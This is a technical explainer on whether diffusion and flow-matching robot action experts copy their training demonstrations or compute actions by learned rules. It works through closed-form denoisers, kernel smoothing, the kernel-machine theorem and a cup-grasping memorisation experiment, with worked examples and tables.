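# Retrieval or learned computation: how to tell how a diffusion action expert uses its observations

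## What an action expert does, and two accounts of how it does it

A robot policy is a program that takes a robot's sensor readings at one moment and outputs the movement the robot should make next. Many current policies are neural networks that generate this movement by denoising, which means they start from random numbers and refine them into motor commands in a few steps. In large systems, the part of the network that does the refining is called the *action expert*. Robots running such networks fold laundry and tidy kitchens, but researchers disagree about how the networks use camera images and other inputs. Some hold that the network in effect looks up the human demonstration that best matches the current scene and replays it. Others treat the network as computing the movement from features of the scene, and look inside it for that computation.

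### Training from demonstrations

Engineers train these policies by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer logs the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), for example, is a policy that makes a humanoid robot pick up an apple and set it down elsewhere. Its model card lists 402 such demonstrations, all given by remote control through a headset.

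The training software cuts the recordings into pairs, each with an observation and an action chunk. The *observation* is everything the policy receives at one moment: camera images, often a written instruction, and *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joint angles, hand pose and gripper. The *action chunk* is the short sequence of commands that came next. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded chunk probable given the observation. The objective doesn't measure whether the apple ends up in the right place, so a network that merely stored the recordings would score very well on it.

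After the robot executes all or the first part of a chunk, the policy runs again on a new observation. A full attempt at a task, called a *rollout*, is therefore a series of short predictions, and a slightly wrong early chunk does not necessarily ruin the attempt.

### From Diffusion Policy to the action expert

Predicting a single best movement fails when people solve a task in more than one way. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a network that minimises its average error will steer into the obstacle. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the method behind image generators. Its network receives the observation and an action chunk filled with noise, predicts the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats. In most of the paper's tasks, the network generated 16 actions at a time, and the robot executed about eight before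 the policy ran again. With 136 demonstrations, a real robot learned to push a T-shaped block onto a target with a 95% success rate, compared with 20% for the better of two older methods. In simulation, the policy went round the block on either side equally often and kept to one side within each rollout.

The current generation attaches the same idea to a much larger model. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, its *backbone*, which encodes the images and the instruction. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "action expert" for the separate set of weights that turns noise into actions. Its action expert has 300 million parameters beside a backbone of 3 billion, and outputs chunks of 50 actions. Its successor, π0.5, keeps this design but first generates a subtask in words ("pick up the plate"), then the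 actions for it. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, pairs a backbone of about 2 billion parameters with a 32-layer action expert. In both designs the action expert receives the images and the instruction only as the backbone's encodings, though the two parts are connected differently.

### Flow matching

These newer action experts learn by *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic. For each training pair the software takes the recorded chunk $x_1$, draws random noise $x_0$ of the same shape, picks a *denoising time* $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

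$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the finished chunk. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the observation $o$, and must predict the *velocity*, which is the action minus the noise. The loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the recipe in this form. (The papers on π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1 print the target as noise minus action. The π0 and GR00T N1 papers then add the prediction when generating, which only works with the sign used here.)

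To generate a chunk, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted velocity in small steps of size $\delta$:

$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

If a chunk were a single number, with noise of −1 and a correct command of 0.6, the velocity would be 1.6, and ten steps of 0.16 would carry −1 to 0.6. Each evaluation of the action expert is one *denoising step*. π0 and π0.5 use ten. Four were enough for every robot tested in *GR00T N1* (2025), and four is still the default in N1.7. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, an optimised version of N1.7 computes the quantities that depend only on the images and instruction once, then reuses them at every step as the noisy chunk changes.

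During a rollout there is no recorded action to aim at, and many pairs of noise and action could have produced a given mixture. Training with squared error pushes the network towards the average velocity over all these pairs. Suppose that for one observation half the demonstrations contain the command +1 and half −1. At $t=0$ the mixture contains no information about the command, so the best prediction points towards the midpoint, 0. A little later, a positive mixture is more likely to have come from +1, so the predicted velocity shifts towards +1. The sample therefore ends near one of the two commands instead of between them. If the only candidates are the stored demonstrations, a formula called the *closed-form denoiser* gives this average directly, without a network.

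### The puzzle

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started the present dispute in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* by asking why diffusion policies work at all. Engineers typically train these policies on 50 to 200 demonstrations, yet the policies have more than 100 million parameters, which makes them closer in size to image generators trained on billions of pictures. The policies of Chi and colleagues roughly fit this description, with 278 million parameters for many of the simulated tasks and 89 million for the convolutional versions on real robots. Training continues until the error on the demonstrations is low and the error on held-out data is high. By the textbook account, this is overfitting and should lead to poor performance, but the policies perform well on the robot.

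He and colleagues also tested the textbook practice of stopping training early. They set aside a third of their data, and the loss on it was lowest around training step 650. At that point the network could not yet reproduce even the actions it had trained on. They conclude that a diffusion policy has to overfit before its actions are accurate.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. It rests on one small dataset and on action errors computed offline, without a trial of the early checkpoint on the robot. Held-out loss also penalises any departure from the one movement the demonstrator made, even if it would have succeeded. The loss would be expected to rise if the network had memorised its demonstrations, but it could also rise if the network had learned a usable rule along with some noise.

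### Two accounts of reaching for a cup

Suppose a robot has been trained to reach for a cup on demonstrations with the cup at many spots on a table. The cup is now four centimetres to the left of the nearest one.

On the *retrieval account*, the network converts the observation into an internal representation, the *retrieval key*, uses it to find the closest stored demonstrations, and reproduces their action chunks. The hand therefore moves toward the demonstrated spot, four centimetres from the cup. It may still grasp the cup, partly because a gripper tolerates some error and partly because the network repeats the lookup for every chunk. Once the wrist camera shows the cup off to one side, a frame from another demonstration may match better. He and colleagues hold a strong version of this account, in which policies recall training sequences "with nearly no generalization", and support it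 with a cup-grasping experiment. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, apply a milder version to current VLAs. They built a policy that averages the chunks of the most similar demonstration frames, with no policy training. It does well enough on a standard benchmark to raise the question of how much more a VLA is doing.

On the *learned-computation account*, the network extracts something like the cup's position relative to the gripper and computes the reach from it, using a rule that also holds in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, so the first chunk already aims four centimetres further left. Training found the rule from the demonstrations, but no single demonstration is the source of today's movement. Chi and colleagues came close to this view in 2023. They shifted the T-shaped block after the robot had finished pushing it and was moving away,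 and the robot turned round and pushed it back, which no demonstration contained. They wrote that the policy "may be able to synthesize novel behavior". A defender of retrieval can fairly reply that the demonstrations were full of misplaced blocks and of robots pushing them, so only the order was new, and a lookup repeated chunk by chunk can produce new orders.

The results in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain as retrieval. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. In mock homes, a model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. A lookup would need a key abstract enough to match a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen with one in a familiar kitchen, and the retrieved motion would still have to fit the new drawer. But both accounts could be right about different policies,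 because π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of mobile-robot data in roughly 100 homes, plus much more data of other kinds, whereas He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small datasets.

Work that examines the network's internals tends to start from the learned-computation account. Wulff and Cangelosi, for instance, corrupt the instruction given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, copy internal activations from a clean run into the corrupted one, and measure how far the predicted velocity recovers. This method can locate the layers through which the instruction affects the action, but it doesn't determine whether the network applies a learned rule to the instruction or uses it as part of a retrieval key.

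### Why the difference matters

The two accounts predict different failures. If the policy retrieves actions from its demonstrations, a cup outside the demonstrated area should produce a smooth, competent-looking reach to the wrong place, and a large distance between the current observation and the nearest demonstration should predict the failure. The lookup policy built by He and colleagues includes such a warning, which flags any observation whose similarity to everything in memory falls below a threshold. If the policy computes its actions, that distance is a poor predictor of failure. The policy may reach a cup in an unfamiliar spot without trouble and miss one in a familiar spot because a shadow has distorted the feature that encodes position. An engineer would address the retrieval failure by adding demonstrations at the missing spots, and the computation failure by adding demonstrations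 under more varied lighting.

The same goes for explanations. An operator who is told "The arm went left because the network located the cup on the left" has reason to expect that moving the cup will move the reach. But if the policy retrieves, the arm went left because the observation resembled a particular demonstration, and that resemblance may have depended on the tablecloth as much as on the cup. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, by displaying the demonstration nearest to a policy's output and calling it the source even though the network computed the movement and the likeness is incidental.

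### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (2023). It began as a testbed for robots that learn tasks one after another, and VLA researchers now use it as a general test of manipulation. It has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual evaluation, which covers 40 of these tasks in four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial changes where the target object is relative to other objects, LIBERO-Object changes which object the robot must move, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene but changes the task. LIBERO-Long requires several manipulations in sequence.

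LIBERO scores are close to the ceiling. Grachev and colleagues measured 97.7% for π0.5 over 2,000 rollouts, and *ΔWAM* (2026) gives 98.6% as the best reported result. But the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a good lookup could do well. *APT* (2026) states that LIBERO "primarily measures in-distribution task completion".

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the same tasks in seven ways: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Some changes reduce success much more than others. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs in the original paper, succeeded in 93.3% of rollouts with a changed background but in only 31.9% with a changed starting pose. Newer models do better, and *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. A fall in success under these changes does not by itself favour either account,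 since a lookup with a robust key can still work under new lighting that makes a computed rule fail. Grachev and colleagues use a fixed subset of 420 altered scenes, so their LIBERO-Plus percentages are not strictly comparable with results on the full set.

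## Stating the two accounts precisely enough to disagree

A robot could match today's scene to a demonstration by comparing pixels. It could also work out where the cup is and compare positions, in which case most of the computation happens before the matching. People call both of these a lookup, so the claim that a policy is a lookup is too vague to test. The closed-form denoiser is a stricter starting point because it works from the stored demonstrations alone, which makes it retrieval by construction.

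### The denoiser that training aims at

We first ignore the observation and consider a dataset of $N$ action chunks, $a_1$ to $a_N$. A noisy chunk $x$ made from $a_i$ at denoising time $t$ is $t a_i$ plus $1-t$ times standard Gaussian noise. If $x$ came from $a_i$, that noise must have been $(x - t a_i)/(1-t)$. The velocity is the chunk minus the noise, which equals $(a_i - x)/(1-t)$. It points from $x$ towards $a_i$, with the speed needed to reach $a_i$ at $t=1$.

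The best prediction is the average of these arrows over all stored chunks, each weighted by the probability that $x$ came from that chunk. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$u(x,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \,\frac{a_i - x}{1-t}, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(-\frac{\|x - t a_i\|^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

Softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) write the formula this way in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* and point out that a sampler that follows this velocity exactly can only end at a training example. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore never generate anything new.

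A policy also receives an observation, and camera images almost never repeat. Each training observation $o_i$ therefore comes with one recorded chunk $a_i$, and the best prediction at $o_i$ is the arrow to that chunk. The training loss has no term for observations outside the dataset.

To get an answer there, somebody has to decide how far each demonstration applies. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, do this with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped measure of similarity. They turn the observation into a retrieval key $z = \phi(o)$ and weight demonstration $i$ by $\exp(-\|z - z_i\|^2 / 2h^2)$, where the *bandwidth* $h$ sets how quickly a demonstration's influence fades with distance. Multiplying the two probabilities adds their exponents:

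$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(-\frac{\|x - t a_i\|^2}{2(1-t)^2} - \frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The action term favours chunks that could have produced the current noisy chunk, and the observation term favours demonstrations recorded in similar situations. At $t=0$ the action term is the same for every demonstration, so only the observation term distinguishes between them. Later, the action term has more influence.

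Statisticians call this Nadaraya–Watson regression, which predicts by averaging known answers with kernel weights. *Support-Conditioned Flow Matching Is Kernel Smoothing* (2026) proves the same equivalence for generators conditioned on a set of reference examples. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) compares the closed-form sampler for time series to "memory-based prediction". Outside robotics, *Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026) also uses the product of an action kernel and an observation kernel to simulate physical systems whose past affects their motion.

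### What the demonstrations leave open

The training data do not determine $\phi$ or $h$. With any key that gives each demonstrated observation its own value, and a small enough $h$, the policy reproduces every demonstration perfectly. Raw pixels work as a key, and so does the cup's position alone, provided no two demonstrations share a position. The policies built on these two keys differ only on observations that nobody demonstrated, which are the ones in dispute.

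Choosing a key therefore means choosing how to generalise. A key that tracks the cup's position relative to the gripper under any lighting needs something that finds cups in images, which is the kind of learned feature the other account describes. The key could even be the reach distance that a learned rule would compute from the image. The nearest demonstration would then be the one whose reach is closest to the computed reach, and with enough demonstrations the lookup would match the rule arbitrarily closely.

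Mishra and Manchester show formally that, with a suitable feature map, their kernel can approximate any continuous pattern of similarity between observations. A demonstration's influence can therefore spread to new scenes in arbitrarily complicated ways. They add that someone has to supply the feature map. This flexibility affects only which demonstrations apply where, since the weights are still positive and sum to one, and the policy still combines only recorded chunks.

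The retrieval account has included a learned key for matching images from the start. He et al. say the matching happens "in a latent space", which they don't specify. The lookup policy they built as a replacement measures closeness with an image encoder trained by contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs of examples together and pushes other pairs apart. Both accounts are therefore compatible with the network computing features from the image, but they can still differ on what the network does with those features.

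The bandwidth raises a similar problem, because a narrow kernel gives weight to only a few demonstrations, while a wide one blends demonstrations that call for different movements. *Support-Conditioned Flow Matching Is Kernel Smoothing* adds that a kernel of equal width in every direction smooths too little along the informative directions and wastes its width on the rest. A key that contained both the cup's position and the colour of the tablecloth would have this problem. A defender of retrieval who is allowed to adjust the key and the bandwidth after seeing the results can fit nearly any behaviour inside the demonstrated area.

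### Copying, mixing and extrapolating

The two accounts are better replaced with three claims. The first, *copying*, is that the policy finds the demonstration with the nearest key and outputs its chunk unchanged. This is roughly what He and colleagues claim. It is the easiest of the three to refute because it requires every output to match a recorded chunk.

*Neighbour mixing* means that several demonstrations contribute, with weights that fall off with distance under a learned key. The policy can average the neighbours, as a k-NN policy does, or choose among them at random. Averaging can produce new movements, but only ones that lie between recorded movements.

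A policy uses an *extrapolating rule* if it computes the action from features by a relation that continues to hold beyond the demonstrations, such as "reach as far as the cup is." A policy can follow a rule over some range and fail beyond it, so the claim must state a range to be testable.

The smallest example that separates the two accounts has two demonstrations, a reach of 0 cm to a cup at 0 cm and a reach of 10 cm to a cup at 10 cm. The retrieval key is the cup's position, the action is a single number, and the linear rule is to reach as far as the cup.

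| Policy | Cup at 0 cm | Cup at 4 cm | Cup at 14 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Kernel average, h = 2 cm | 0.00 | 0.76 | 10.00 |
| Kernel average, h = 5 cm | 1.19 | 4.01 | 9.73 |
| Linear rule | 0 | 4 | 14 |

With the cup at 4 cm, the distances to the demonstrated cups are 4 and 6 cm. At $h = 2$ the weights are proportional to $e^{-16/8}$ and $e^{-36/8}$, or about 92% and 8%, so the average reach is 0.76 cm. At $h = 5$ the weights are about 60% and 40%, and the average reach is 4.01 cm. The linear rule gives 4 cm, and the difference is too small to measure on a real robot.

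This agreement doesn't hold at every cup position. With the cup at 14 cm, the average at $h = 5$ is 9.73 cm, and no bandwidth can take it past 10 cm, because an average of 0 and 10 with positive weights lies between them. The wide kernel also misses the demonstrated cup at 0, reaching to 1.19 cm instead. An observer who had only the result at 4 cm could therefore mistake the kernel average for the rule, but a second measurement at 0 or 14 cm would correct the mistake.

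The closed-form sampler picks one demonstration, with the weights above as probabilities, and outputs its chunk rather than the average in the table. For the cup at 4 cm and $h = 5$, it reaches 0 cm in about 60% of draws and 10 cm in about 40%. The initial velocity points at the average, 4.01 cm, but the action term then pulls the sample to one chunk or the other.

The mean of many draws from the exact sampler would be 4.01 cm, even though none of the sampled actions would reach for the cup. A researcher who averages actions over random seeds before comparing them with the demonstrations could therefore mistake random copying for interpolation.

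### A policy made from the formula

Mishra and Manchester turned the formula into a working robot policy. For each observation, the policy fetches the nearest few hundred or few thousand demonstration frames, computes the weights, and denoises in 100 steps. It measures distance after rescaling the observations by the spread of those neighbours, so that measurements with large numerical ranges don't dominate. Preparation took half a second, compared with 4 hours 20 minutes of training for a diffusion policy on the same task.

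The policy differs from the exact formula in one way. At each step, it makes several randomly perturbed versions of the noisy chunk, computes the weights for each and averages the results. This lets the output settle between recorded chunks, but never outside the region they span. In the cup example, the output could reach 4 cm but not 14 cm.

On PushT, the block-pushing task from Chi and colleagues' work, the closed-form policy covered 80% of the target area in simulation. A policy that copies the single nearest chunk (1-NN) covered 63%, and a trained transformer diffusion policy 79%. On a real arm, the closed-form policy used only simulated demonstrations and still returned the block to its target in 72% of 25 attempts. The other tests used Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each. These are the success rates on four of them:

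| Policy | Can | Square | Transport | ToolHang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Closed-form policy | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Trained diffusion policy, convolutional | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Trained diffusion policy, transformer | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

On Square, in which the robot fits a square nut over a peg, the closed-form policy closes most of the performance gap between 1-NN and the trained policies. It uses the same rescaled distance as 1-NN, so a better key cannot explain the gain. The gain could come from mixing neighbours, from the random perturbations, or from drawing fresh noise, which may free a stuck robot where 1-NN would return the same chunk again. Mishra and Manchester varied the bandwidth and the perturbation size on Square and found good performance across orders of magnitude of both, so the policy's success doesn't depend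 on careful tuning of either. But they did not test these possible causes separately against 1-NN.

The results on Can, a task in which the robot moves a drinks can, suggest the opposite. The closed-form policy succeeded in 29% of attempts and the trained policies in nearly all. Mishra and Manchester suspect that the can's wider range of starting positions explains the gap. If so, we would expect this gap if a trained network had learned how the reach depends on the can's position. But the gap would also fit a network that mixes neighbours using a better key, such as the can's position relative to the gripper, and nobody ran the closed-form policy with that key.

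The whole comparison has two limits. The policies received object and gripper positions as numbers, so they did not have to find the objects in an image, which is the hardest part of building a visual key. The trained policies' Robomimic scores come from Chi and colleagues' paper, with the evaluation set-up copied as closely as possible.

Mishra and Manchester also found that on PushT, both the closed-form policy and a trained one sometimes went into a loop when the block was in the top left quarter of the screen. The robot executes a chunk, ends up in nearly the same situation, and receives nearly the same chunk again. They attribute the loops to sparse data. They propose using the closed-form policy as a "diagnostic and mechanistic surrogate" for trained diffusion policies, to find where the data is sparse and which tasks are difficult before starting hours of training.

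The diagnostic half of this proposal is reasonable. Computing the weights takes milliseconds, and a region where one distant demonstration has nearly all the weight deserves attention whatever the trained network does. A shared failure isn't enough to establish the mechanistic half, because a network that fits a rule also has little information where data are sparse and might loop for that reason instead. The scores also don't always agree. The authors cite ToolHang as a similarity because it is hard for both the closed-form policy and the convolutional network, but the transformer reached 0.87 on the same task, so anyone relying on the closed-form policy as a surrogate would have wrongly blamed the data.

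Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a policy learns rules. A diffusion policy trained only on PushT frames with the block on the left half of the screen scored 0.36 on the task, and one trained on all frames scored 0.90. If the left-half policy had learned to push a block wherever it lay, it should have done better. But it received absolute coordinates, so nothing in its training encouraged it to treat the two halves alike.

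### Why trained networks depart from the formula

The closed-form denoiser minimises the training loss, yet the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that trained models usually don't reproduce their training sets. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, where researchers can compare the network directly with the formula.

Bertrand and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter network on sets of 10 to 10,000 small images. With 10 images, the network followed the formula closely. With more, it followed the formula less closely, and from about 3,000 images onwards its outputs clearly differed from the nearest training image. They also tested the popular explanation that the random targets used in flow matching cause the generalisation. Training directly on the formula's exact velocity gave equally good or slightly better images, which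 rules out the random targets as the main cause. They conclude that a network generalises when it fails to fit the formula.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the proposed reasons for this failure into three groups. The network may have too little capacity for the dataset. Training may stop before memorisation begins, or use a learning rate too high to reach the sharp minimum that memorisation requires. The architecture may also favour other solutions, as when a convolutional network processes each patch of an image locally. In an action expert, locality in time might allow the network to join the start of one demonstrated movement to the end of another, but these image experiments did not test that.

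Marion and Wu consider it essentially settled why image models don't memorise. The number of training steps before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on a large dataset ends long before that point. In their own experiments, larger models began memorising sooner.

By contrast, the policies that He and colleagues examined had few demonstrations, large networks and long training, so the theory predicts that such policies will copy, at least near demonstrated observations. He and colleagues illustrate this with points sampled from a star-shaped curve. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when there were 20 of them and traced the whole star when there were 100,000.

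Overfitting alone doesn't prove copying. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) separates overfitting the training objective from reproducing training samples, and cites evidence that models can overfit the objective and still generate novel outputs.

How closely a network agrees with the formula also depends on the inputs used to compare them. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on ImageNet. Near noisy versions of training images, larger networks matched the formula more closely. But the path from pure noise to a finished image soon left those regions, and outside them larger networks departed further from the formula. When the researchers started from a training image with noise added, the network restored the original at noise levels up to roughly 80% of the way to pure noise. The same network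 can therefore reproduce training images or generate new ones, depending on the input. A comparison made only on noised demonstrations would show agreement with the formula whether or not the policy copies during a rollout.

Theory also allows outcomes that are neither copies nor averages. In *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, Zeno, Manor and colleagues analysed small denoisers with the smallest possible weights, trained on orthogonal data points. Sampling ended at a training point, at a sum of several training points or, when it stopped early, at a more general point on the surface the data lie on. A sum can fall outside the convex hull of the training points, but a kernel average cannot. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a milder effect, in which smoother weights delay the collapse onto a single training point. The random perturbations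 in Mishra and Manchester's policy work in a similar way.

None of this settles how a policy acts on an observation that falls between two it was trained on. A generator without an input has to underfit its training data to produce anything new, but a policy could reproduce every demonstrated chunk perfectly and still act sensibly when a cup is in a new place.

Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, worked out one way this could happen. They assume that the network fits the data exactly at every observed condition, and that among all velocity fields with this property, training finds the one that changes most smoothly with the condition. If there are only two observed conditions, the velocity elsewhere is a straight-line mixture of the two known velocities. For the two cups, with $z$ as the cup's position, this gives

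$$\left(1-\frac{z}{10}\right)\frac{0-x}{1-t} + \frac{z}{10}\cdot\frac{10-x}{1-t} = \frac{z-x}{1-t}$$

which is an arrow pointing at $z$. The policy reaches 4 cm for the cup at 4, and 14 cm for the cup at 14, where the weights are −0.4 and 1.4. A network that had memorised both demonstrations perfectly, and did nothing more than vary its velocity smoothly between them, would behave exactly like the extrapolating rule. (This holds only if the network is smooth in the cup's position. Smoothness in pixel values could give something quite different.) In a toy test with two conditions, a small trained network behaved much like the straight-line mixture.

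*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also starts from smoothing across conditions but reaches the opposite prediction. Under its assumptions, a network that has not yet resolved how the output depends on the input generates a local mixture of the outputs that belong to nearby conditions. For a cup at 4 cm, the robot would sometimes reach to 0 cm and sometimes to 10 cm.

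The two accounts disagree about the weights. In Pfrommer and colleagues' solution, the weights depend only on the condition and can be negative. In Sharma and colleagues' solution, they also depend on how well the noisy sample fits each nearby condition, as in the closed-form denoiser, and stay positive. In an experiment with a rapidly oscillating curve, an undertrained flow model put much of its output near the peaks and troughs, while four standard probabilistic methods centred theirs on the smoothed middle. The assumption about the weights described trained networks well over much of the denoising path, but less well near $t=1$.

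The two results cover different stages of training: Pfrommer and colleagues' applies when the model fits its training data exactly, and Sharma and colleagues' applies when the fit is still incomplete. An action expert may be in both situations at once if it fits its demonstrations almost perfectly but has learned only roughly how actions should change with the image. Sharma and colleagues included a PushT policy. The spread of its samples covered held-out chunks about as often as it should until overfitting began, and less often afterwards. That fits their theory of early training, but robot policies are usually trained past that stage.

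### Whether every trained network is a kernel machine

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to reduce all deep learning to retrieval. A kernel machine predicts with a sum $\sum_i a_i K(q, q_i) + b$, where $q$ is the new input, the $q_i$ are the stored training inputs and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. Domingos describes this as a method that "simply memorizes the data". If every trained network is a kernel machine, the retrieval account seems to be correct, and settling the dispute would not require experiments on robots.

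The proof is short. Let $f_s(q)$ be the network's output for input $q$ after training for a time $s$. Gradient descent moves the parameters $w$ in the direction that reduces the total loss. In the limit of tiny steps, the chain rule gives the resulting change in the output:

$$\frac{d f_s(q)}{ds} = -\sum_i L_i'(s)\, K_s(q, q_i), \qquad K_s(q,q_i) = \nabla_w f_s(q)\cdot\nabla_w f_s(q_i)$$

Here $L_i'$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output on that example. For squared error, this is proportional to how far the output is from the target. The *tangent kernel* $K_s$ is large when a parameter change that alters the output at $q_i$ also alters it at $q$. Adding up the changes in the output at $q$ over training gives the final output as the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example. Domingos then splits each contribution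 into a coefficient $a_i$ and a *path kernel*, the tangent kernel summed over training.

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed after training, but in this one they change with the input $q$, as Domingos acknowledges. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) obtains fixed coefficients only by assuming that no training example's loss derivative changes sign during training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to keep the sum over training time. On their reading, the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine whose kernel keeps changing.

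The word "approximately" in Domingos's title is less of a problem. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for classification networks of finite size trained in finite steps.

The decisive objection is that the theorem covers rules too. For example, training the linear model $f(z) = wz$ on the two cups from $w=0$ ends at $w=1$. The model's tangent kernel is $z z'$, so the trained model in kernel form is $f(z) = 0.1 \times (10 \times z)$, where 10 is the position of the second demonstrated cup. The first cup, at 0, contributes nothing. For a cup at 14 cm, this gives 14. The extrapolating rule is therefore itself an exact kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for linear regression.

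This kernel gives a cup at 14 cm a "similarity" of 140 to the demonstration at 10 cm, but gives that demonstration a similarity of only 100 to itself, so the highest similarity doesn't identify the closest match. The kernels in the closed-form policy fade with distance, and their weights add up to one, which is why the policy's output can't leave the demonstrated range. Domingos's kernels need not have either property. He uses the theorem to explain why networks can fail away from their training data, as kernel methods often do in high dimensions, but that explanation needs a kernel that fades with distance.

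Courtois and colleagues also checked this experimentally by training networks to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple algorithm solves this task perfectly by counting the boundary points it crosses. A standard image network reached almost 100% accuracy on familiar shapes but failed on more complicated ones. For a one-dimensional version, the researchers designed a small network whose structure could carry out the algorithm. When it was wide enough, it learned a correct solution from examples with 10 boundary points, and its error on examples with 20 was about $10^{-7}$. A slight change to the architecture stopped it from learning the task. Gradient-based training therefore produced one network that learned a rule and another that didn't, so we can't use a theorem about gradient descent in general to determine whether a given policy has learned one.

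Each of an action expert's training examples combines a noisy chunk, a denoising time and an observation, and its output is a velocity. The theorem therefore splits each velocity into contributions from such examples, and it takes several evaluations to produce the finished chunk. This means the decomposition is not a list of demonstrations whose movements the robot is replaying. Researchers could still use it to find out which demonstrations pushed a particular output in which direction, but they would get such an answer whether the policy had learned the rule or was copying.

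## Checking whether the outputs copy demonstrations

A researcher can test the copying claim with only the policy's outputs and its training recordings, by checking whether the two still match when the scene is new. He et al. ran this test in their cup-grasping experiment.

### The cup experiment

The robot was an arm with a camera on its wrist, and a second, fixed camera showed the whole scene. To record a demonstration, a person grasped the cup while wearing reflective markers on the palm and fingers. A motion-capture system tracked the markers, and software turned the hand's movement into targets for the arm and gripper.

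The researchers recorded one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, which they spaced evenly over the workspace, leaving a square in the middle empty. Then they trained a diffusion policy with Chi and colleagues' standard code and confirmed that it could reproduce the 30 demonstrations.

Next came four series of changed scenes. For each, He and colleagues state what they would expect from a policy that generalises over actions:

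- **Cup between demonstrated positions.** The movement should be a blend of the neighbouring demonstrations.
- **Cup moved slowly through the empty square,** from one demonstrated position to another. The movement should blend the demonstrations to some extent and get worse in the middle.
- **Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view.** The movement should get worse with distance.
- **Distractors, with the cup at a demonstrated position.** The researchers added objects such as a hammer and a roll of tape, changed the lighting, and finally replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The movement should get worse as the distractors become more severe, and the animals should make it erratic.

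They report that all four expectations failed, and that in every case the policy "almost exactly reproduces one of the training action sequences".

### The similarity score

To measure this, they compare the policy's movement $\tau_r$ with the closest demonstrated movement $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$. The distance $s$ between two movements is the average straight-line distance between matched points. The similarity score is

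$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau_r, \tau_1)}{s(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 10 cm apart. An exact copy of either one is 0 cm from it, so $S = 1$. A movement halfway between them is 5 cm from each, so $S = 0.5$. A movement one tenth of the way from one to the other is 1 cm from the nearer one, so $S = 0.9$. The score is negative when the output is farther from its closest demonstration than the two demonstrations are from each other.

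Applied to the earlier example, with demonstrated cups at 0 and 10 cm, the formula gives these scores:

| Policy | Cup at 0 cm | Cup at 4 cm | Cup at 14 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel average, h = 2 cm | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Kernel average, h = 5 cm | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Linear rule | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the cup is at a demonstrated position, the linear rule scores 1 because the correct movement is the demonstrated one. At 4 cm, the score distinguishes the rule from copying but not from a wide kernel. At 14 cm, only the rule has a low score, and both kernel averages look like copies.

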